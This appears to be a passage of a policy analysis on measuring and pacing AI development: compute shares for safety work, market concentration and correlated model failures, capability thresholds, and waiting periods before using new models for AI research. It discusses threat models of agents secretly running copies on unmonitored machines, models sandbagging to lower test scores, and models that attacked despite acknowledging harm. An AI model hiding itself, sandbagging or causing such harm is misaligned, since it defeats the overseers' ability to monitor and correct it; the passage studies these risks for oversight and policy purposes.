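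Anthropic included compute allocation in the measurements it began publishing in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in the week of 13–20 July, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work and about 12% to research and development driven by AI. One week is a short sample, and a large training run that began the week after could have changed both shares.

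Anthropic discusses two rules a company could base on such figures: reserving some compute for safety work and capping the share available to AI research agents. The cap would limit delegation directly, since agents can't do research without chips. It would also be fairly practical to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development.

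In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to do the checking. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of work, the user, the model and the data. It would then sort the jobs into AI capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, a company that is not trying to slow down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, while a company that is trying to slow down uses 20% for that research and 51% for serving customers. Moving chips from research to serving customers would probably raise revenue and usage, so a market measure could rise while the company was becoming safer.

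Dean and Larsen admit that the simple version would fail against a company determined to cheat, which might label a research job as customer service. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. An auditor could then easily detect a fall from 66% to 20%. But if that means six percentage points, the error is as large as the whole share Anthropic gave to safety work in July.

For now, the public depends on what AI companies choose to reveal. Chan and Huamani note that most information about AI and its risks comes from these companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check figures like these. That should help, but METR already had extensive access in the autumn and still could not publish most of its best evidence.

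### When everyone depends on the same model

Shared failure needs no plotter and no secret model. It can result from a model that everyone can buy and that nearly always works.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of an AI failure on any day. On average, ten of them fail each day. If each firm has its own system and the failures are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of all 1,000 failing together is 1 in 10^2,000. Now suppose they all use one model, and a fault in it stops every firm. No firm fails on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The average is still ten a day, so a measure of reliability per firm would be the same in both cases.

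The second case is worse because large failures often do disproportionate damage. If ten hospitals lose their systems, they can send patients elsewhere, but if a thousand do, there may be nowhere to send them. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. The accident did not involve an AI model, but it gives some idea of the scale.

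Economists already have a measure of how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results gives 2,000 for five companies with 20% each (5 × 400), 4,000 for one company with 60% and four with 10% (3,600 + 400), and 10,000 for a monopoly. The 2023 US merger guidelines treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so even the market with five equal companies would have qualified. Customers in all three markets might get the same amount of useful work done, in which case an index of total usefulness would be the same for each market.

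The concentration index is closely related to the danger in the example. The table assumes that each model has a 1% chance of failing each day, independently of the others, and that a failure stops every firm using that model. The last column also assumes that damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail together, so doubling that number quadruples the damage.

| Who supplies the 1,000 firms | Concentration index | Average failures a day | Firms one fault can stop | Average damage, compared with separate systems |
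|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own system | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Five equal suppliers | 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 19 times |
| One with 60%, four with 10% | 4,000 | 10 | Up to 600 | 37 times |
| One supplier | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 91 times |

On these assumptions, doubling the concentration index from 2,000 to 4,000 roughly doubles the average damage, though the average number of failures stays the same. Having damage grow with the square of the number of failures is only a convenient choice. If damage grew in direct proportion to the number of failures, concentration would not affect the average damage.

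### Different companies, similar mistakes

The table probably understates the danger, because models from different companies do not fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

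This evidence is about exam questions, and an outage or a successful attack may spread differently. A power cut at one company's data centre doesn't affect a competitor's, but an attack that works on one model may work on several. Models can also share bad tendencies. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, the six models that often attacked despite saying it would harm real people came from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

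Using one model to check another works less well when the two make similar mistakes. If a model misreads 10% of medical scans, and a second model independently misses 10% of those mistakes, 1% of scans end up wrong. If the second model shares half of the first model's mistakes, at least 5% of scans end up wrong.

They also make market shares look safer than they are. If ρ is the correlation between any two suppliers' failures, the spread in the number of failures is the same as it would be with independent suppliers and a concentration index of

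$$H_{\text{effective}} = H + \rho\,(10{,}000 - H)$$

With five equal suppliers and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective index is 2,000 + 0.5 × 8,000 = 6,000. That is higher than the index for a market of independent suppliers where one has a 60% share. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for serious failures, and the 60% agreement on exam questions is not a substitute for one. Regulators could get a better estimate by giving the leading models the same attacks and unusual cases, then counting how often they fail together.

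### Whose market share, and in what unit?

A concentration index also depends on what the regulator counts. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports data from Vercel, which runs a gateway that developers use to buy access to many companies' models. In July 2026 Anthropic had 65.1% of the spending on the gateway but 30% of the tokens, because its models cost much more per token. Anthropic's share alone would add more than 4,200 points to the index if the regulator counted spending, but only 900 if it counted tokens.

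Spending is a better guide to which company can afford the next generation of chips. Token counts are closer to how much text the models read and write, though a long routine summary may use more tokens than a short decision about a loan. The data cover only one gateway, so they leave out customers who buy directly from a developer and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

Compute is another possible unit, and it would include internal use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found in May that the leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power, although Anthropic and OpenAI could increase their shares quickly. Individual companies' shares are much less certain. Epoch AI's data on chip users gives wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders do not know how their parent companies divide chips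 between AI labs, cloud customers and other products.

### Revenue and user counts as stand-ins

Revenue and user numbers are easier to obtain, and laws already use both. California's SB 53 has a revenue test, and the EU's AI Act counts business users. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can hardly fake billions of dollars from customers. If companies pay more for AI, it is probably doing more for them, though Todd acknowledges that competition may keep the price below the real value.

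Total revenue can hide a change in concentration. In Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, even without either company growing faster than usual.

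User counts can give nearly the opposite impression from revenue, because they mostly reflect small customers even when large ones provide most of the money. According to the research site Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they provided 74% of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The large customers made up roughly 0.03% of all customers and paid an average of about $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for the small ones.

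Revenue can also rise while few people use a company's most capable model. Willison (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, though the company was struggling to attract users to its best model. Revenue and user numbers are therefore reasonable measures for deciding which companies are big enough to regulate, but much weaker evidence of who has the strongest AI or what would happen if it failed.

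### Measuring what would stop

To judge the damage from a shared failure, a regulator needs to know which services would stop without a model and how long they would take to recover. Suppose two regions have 100 hospitals each, all paying the same amount for the same model. Hospitals in the first region use it to draft letters, while those in the second use it to check drug doses and no longer employ enough pharmacists to do this by hand. The model's market share, revenue and user numbers are the same in both regions, but an outage would be a nuisance in the first and an emergency in the second.

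A hospital could test this by switching the model off for an hour, much as it tests its backup generator. The regulator could then add up the results by supplier. If 70 of the 100 hospitals in the second region could not work safely without one company's model, that number would be more useful than the company's share of sales.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They propose this to prevent coups, but it would also reduce the damage from a fault in one model. Separate providers may still rely on the same infrastructure. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, so a service that used one company's model and kept the other's as a backup might lose both if they ran in the same data centre. An inventory of suppliers should therefore include the data centres and cloud companies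 that each model depends on.

An assessment of AI failure also needs to count the people who could take over the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, even before it can do the whole job. Hospitals might then find that the pharmacists they planned to call on had retired and that few students had trained to replace them. Drills would reveal the shortage, but hospitals would have to start them years before they needed the staff, because pharmacists take years to train.

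## Setting thresholds and combining measures

After deciding what to measure, a company or regulator has to choose a threshold and decide how early to act and who applies the rule. It should start from a single threat model, because nobody can judge whether a threshold is right for AI risk in general.

METR studied rogue deployments, in which agents run inside an AI company without its staff knowing. A threshold for this risk should use the measure closest to the decisive step, which is the step that the harm requires and that models find hardest. Here, that step is getting copies of the agent running on unmonitored machines and keeping them hidden. The best measure would be a realistic simulation of this step. If nobody has built a good one, the 50% time horizon on software and security tasks is a rough substitute. For example, if the company's security staff think the step would take a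 skilled person about a week, they might want new safeguards in place before the horizon reaches 40 hours.

Time horizon doesn't measure stealth, and METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth than at ordinary software work. The horizon will therefore probably reach 40 hours before agents can stay hidden, and a threshold that triggers too early is safer than one that triggers too late. Time horizon can be tested only once the model works, but the company can get an earlier warning by tracking pretraining loss. Loss doesn't measure whether an agent could hide, but an unusually steep fall would be a reason to test the horizon as soon as the model works instead of waiting for the next scheduled test.

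The rule also has to specify who runs the tests and how hard they must try to bring out a model's full capabilities. The company policies reviewed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include such tests, a schedule for them, and conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short. Under a framework from ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, private verifiers accredited by the government might check companies, but only the government could impose binding consequences. This division is sensible because a private tester that depends on developers for work has a reason to avoid ordering a halt.

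### How early to act

Suppose the best model has an estimated horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every 105 days, which is close to the recent rate. The time left before the threshold is

$$t = 105 \times \log_2\frac{40}{16} \approx 139 \text{ days}$$

The estimate could be badly wrong. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which also had an estimate of at least 16 hours, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the true horizon is 8.5 hours, the company has about 235 days, but if it is 55 hours, the model has already crossed the threshold.

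The frequency of testing matters as much as the estimate. At this rate, horizons grow 3.3-fold in six months, so a company that tested twice a year could measure 16 hours, take no action, and measure 53 hours the next time. To catch a model before it reaches 40 hours, the company would have to act at about 12 hours (40 ÷ 3.3), even with perfect measurements. This model has already passed that level.

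Safeguards also take time to install. A rule that allows for all of these delays and errors would require action when the estimate reaches

$$A = \frac{H}{u \times 2^{(g+s)/d}}$$

where H is the horizon by which safeguards must be working, g is the gap between tests, s is the time needed to install the safeguards, and d is the doubling time. The allowance for error, u, is how many times higher than the estimate the true horizon might be. For the interval above, it is 55 ÷ 16, or about 3.4.

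| Gap between tests | Time to install safeguards | Allowance for error | Act when the estimate reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None | 12 hours |
| 6 months | 6 months | None | 3.6 hours |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.4 times | 1 hour |
| 1 month | 1 month | 3.4 times | 7.8 hours |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 times | 18 hours |

A company with slow safeguards, rare tests and a poor measurement would have to act at one hour, a level that models passed before GPT-5 came out. It could use a smaller allowance for error, but that would raise the chance of acting too late. It would do better to test monthly, prepare the safeguards in advance and pay for more long tasks. Then it could wait until 18 hours, which in this example is just over two weeks away.

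Tests should be run for new models as well as at fixed intervals. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases in 2026 at 49 days, so a company on that schedule would release three or four models between tests held six months apart. ARI's framework would require companies to report quarterly on how far they have automated AI research, and to report any material change within four business days.

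Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Westover adds that a model can do harm before its developer deploys it, because someone might steal it. A company with poor security therefore needs a wider safety margin.

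With these numbers, the whole rule could be short:

> The company tests every new model before staff use it for research, and all models in use at least monthly. If an outside evaluator estimates that a model's horizon is above 18 hours on the named version of the task suite, the company has one month to show that its monitors catch at least 90 of 100 planted attacks. If it can't, it withdraws the model's access to internal servers until it can.

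### When the measures disagree

A policy that uses several measures needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a regulator uses three measures to test 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. Each measure flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, and the measures' errors are independent. The weighted score in the table adds one point for each flag, and the regulator acts on any model with at least two points.

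| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 100 | Safe models stopped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 20 | 90 |
| Any one of the three triggers | 1 | 244 |
| All three must trigger | 49 | 1 |
| Weighted score with equal weights | 10 | 25 |
| Any one triggers a closer inspection | 6 | 12 |

In the last row, each flagged model gets a more expensive inspection, which catches 95% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. This rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than the weighted score, but the regulator has to carry out 343 inspections. Companies already use broad exams this way.

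The right rule for combining measures also depends on how they relate to the threat. If they are different ways of detecting the same ability, any one of them should be enough to cross the threshold, because each may miss what another catches. If the harm requires several conditions at once, the rule should require all of them. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, for example, combines heavy reliance on a system with the system's access and capacity for subterfuge, since a system without access to anything important could do little damage.

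Requiring several conditions is harder to justify when the harm doesn't depend on them. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal to Congress would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Like the revenue test in California's SB 53, these financial conditions don't measure danger. They would exempt a company with $300 million in revenue and an $800 million research budget, however dangerous its model was.

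A weighted score is flawed in a different way, because a low value on one measure can cancel a high value on another. Being bad at long software projects does not make a model any safer if it could help build a pathogen. Weighted scores are therefore better for deciding which models to inspect first than for deciding which to stop.

It is also optimistic to treat the errors as independent, as the table does. A model that sandbags may lower its scores on all three tests at once, and in the worst case using three tests would catch no more than using one. A capability test, a record of how staff use the model and a log of past incidents are less likely to fail together than three benchmarks are.

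### Thresholds stated as risk

A framework could also limit the risk itself, without choosing an index. As Yu and colleagues explain, engineers in some industries define acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. An AI rule could similarly allow no more than one chance in 1,000 per year that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. Any measure could inform the estimate of that probability, and better safeguards would lower it even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

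*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering to AI. Assessors trace the paths from a system's abilities to harm in society, estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then combine the estimates in a report card. They use broad bands, such as powers of ten, because they have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate exact probabilities.

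AI is harder to assess than a power station. Engineers can assess a station by combining the known failure rates of its pumps, valves and generators. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these, and that the model may also fail in new ways.

When risk estimates are broad ranges, assessors may be unable to tell whether a model meets a threshold. Suppose they think that between one and ten groups a year will try to build a weapon with a model's help, that 1–10% of those groups will get past its safeguards, and that 1–10% of those that do will succeed only because of the help. The low estimates give one successful attack in 10,000 years, and the high estimates give one in ten years. A limit of one in 1,000 years is well inside that range. Errors in the three estimates may partly cancel out, but not by enough to settle whether the model meets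 the limit.

Safety tests rarely provide the numbers needed to estimate real risk. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts, the risk still depends on how often people send such prompts and what they do with the answers. Yu and colleagues calculate that the implied risk of two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed test only for known, predefined risks, so there is especially little evidence about unforeseen dangers.

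Westover expects companies under commercial pressure to settle such uncertain judgements in their own favour, with an auditor's approval. That is a good reason not to make a risk estimate the only trigger. The estimate is more useful earlier, when a drafter is choosing the threshold. A government could decide what risk it will tolerate, work out roughly how much help to attackers that allows, and then write the threshold as a trial result that testers can measure.

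### What a limit rewards

A limit on usefulness restricts benefits along with dangers. The 40-hour rule would apply to a model used to repair hospital software as well as to one that could hide on a company's servers. The rule is easier to defend if exceeding the limit leads to more monitoring, which the hospital could accept, than if it leads to a ban.

Such a limit also rewards a developer for making its system look less useful than it is. A company could sell one agent that breaks a week-long project into eight-hour jobs and another that does the jobs, and each might test below 40 hours. The rule should therefore apply to any set of models and tools that customers or staff can easily combine.

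Westover worries that if a bad result can halt a model, companies will release less and avoid running models on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking evaluations. Outsiders would then know less about the best models. A regulator could reduce this incentive by treating a missing test as a failed one.

A company also has little reason to improve its safeguards while its model is just under the threshold. Liability can give it more reason to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that complying with AI law should not protect a company from being sued for failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

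Even if everyone is honest, the meaning of a fixed threshold can change. Suppose a rule covers any model that can carry out a certain attack for $10,000 or less, and the price of computing halves every year. A model that needs $80,000 to carry out the attack today will come under the rule in three years without gaining any new abilities. That is appropriate if the rule is meant to track what attackers can afford, but not if it is meant to track new abilities.

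Tests also become less useful over time, and replacing them changes the scale. If several models average 16 hours on the old task suite and 11 on the new one, a threshold of 40 hours on the old suite corresponds to roughly 27.5 on the new one, provided the ratio is the same for longer tasks. The policy should state in advance how testers will make this conversion, or the company and the regulator will argue about it when a model is close to the threshold.

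Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on it, but outside researchers then can't check whether it measures the right thing. According to R&D World, a US order of 2 June 2026 is based on cyber capability as measured by a classified benchmark.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can see how staff use a model as well as how it performs on tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

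Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Six people can't check everything at a company whose agents make more than a billion decisions a month, so they have to choose what to examine. They may also come to sympathise with the people they work beside, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Amodei wants the law to require access. For a threshold, the most important protection is that the company can't redact the finding on whether the model crossed it. The public can manage without the confidential data behind an estimate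 of 18 hours, but it needs to know the estimate and the finding.

Amodei thinks the government should be able to use a well-defined process to block releases, training and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the government should have this power, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

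### A waiting period for AI research

A policy can also limit a particular use of AI instead of its ability, which preserves most of the benefits. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. Amodei's second essay, from the end of that month, gives one concrete answer.

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can understand them. A company could still sell the new model to a hospital or bank while it waited. Under Amodei's plan, a model that crossed a capability threshold also could not go ahead without matching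 gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. The company also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

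Researchers carry on with the previous model during a wait, so a single 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days. If the old model makes research r_old times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it r_new times as fast, a wait of W days costs

$$\text{delay} = W\left(1 - \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

Suppose a company must wait 60 days before using a new model for research. Its old model doubles the speed of research, and the new one would make it 2.5 times as fast. During the wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 150. It can then make up the missing 30 in 12 days with the new model, so the wait delays its research by 12 days. If the new model would instead make research four times as fast, the delay would be 30 days. The wait therefore has the most effect when each model is a large improvement on the last, which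 is also when it is most needed.

The rule would apply to each new frontier model in turn, so the delays could add up to more than 60 days. Lifland estimated the total with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
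|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Both sets of estimates rely on the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. He also generously assumes that the 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the postponement, so the company can use what it learns when training starts.

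In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the waiting period would add far less time than that. Dean and Larsen propose capping the computing power used for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027, which they estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A government could adopt both rules, since the waiting period limits which models researchers use and the cap limits how much computing power they have.

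Some critics want a much greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The modelling supports the critics' view that the wait would gain little time, but it can't show how much time safety research needs.

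Even a short delay can hurt a company that acts alone. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times links the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to investor pressure. A US law would impose the same wait on every American competitor, but not on Chinese ones.

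The longer wait would also change how a company works. If it finished a significantly better model every 49 days, a 14-day wait would give its researchers 35 days with each model before the next one was finished. With a 60-day wait, they would never be allowed to use the newest model, because the next one would always be finished before the wait ended.

A use rule still needs a measure of ability to decide which models have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a stricter rule, which would block all internal use except safety testing, and proposes comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. If the threshold were five points on a capabilities index, a company could not avoid the wait by improving its models two points at a time, because the third model would be six points above the last one that had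 waited.

In annawang's version, the waiting period starts when the company files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, so the company can't swap in a better model partway through. It may continue training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused research progress build up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

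Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work is harder to police. A model that helps build a better monitor may also write code that speeds up the next training run, and the company has an incentive to call the whole project safety research. During the wait, an embedded evaluator could read a sample of the new model's logs to see what staff asked it to do.
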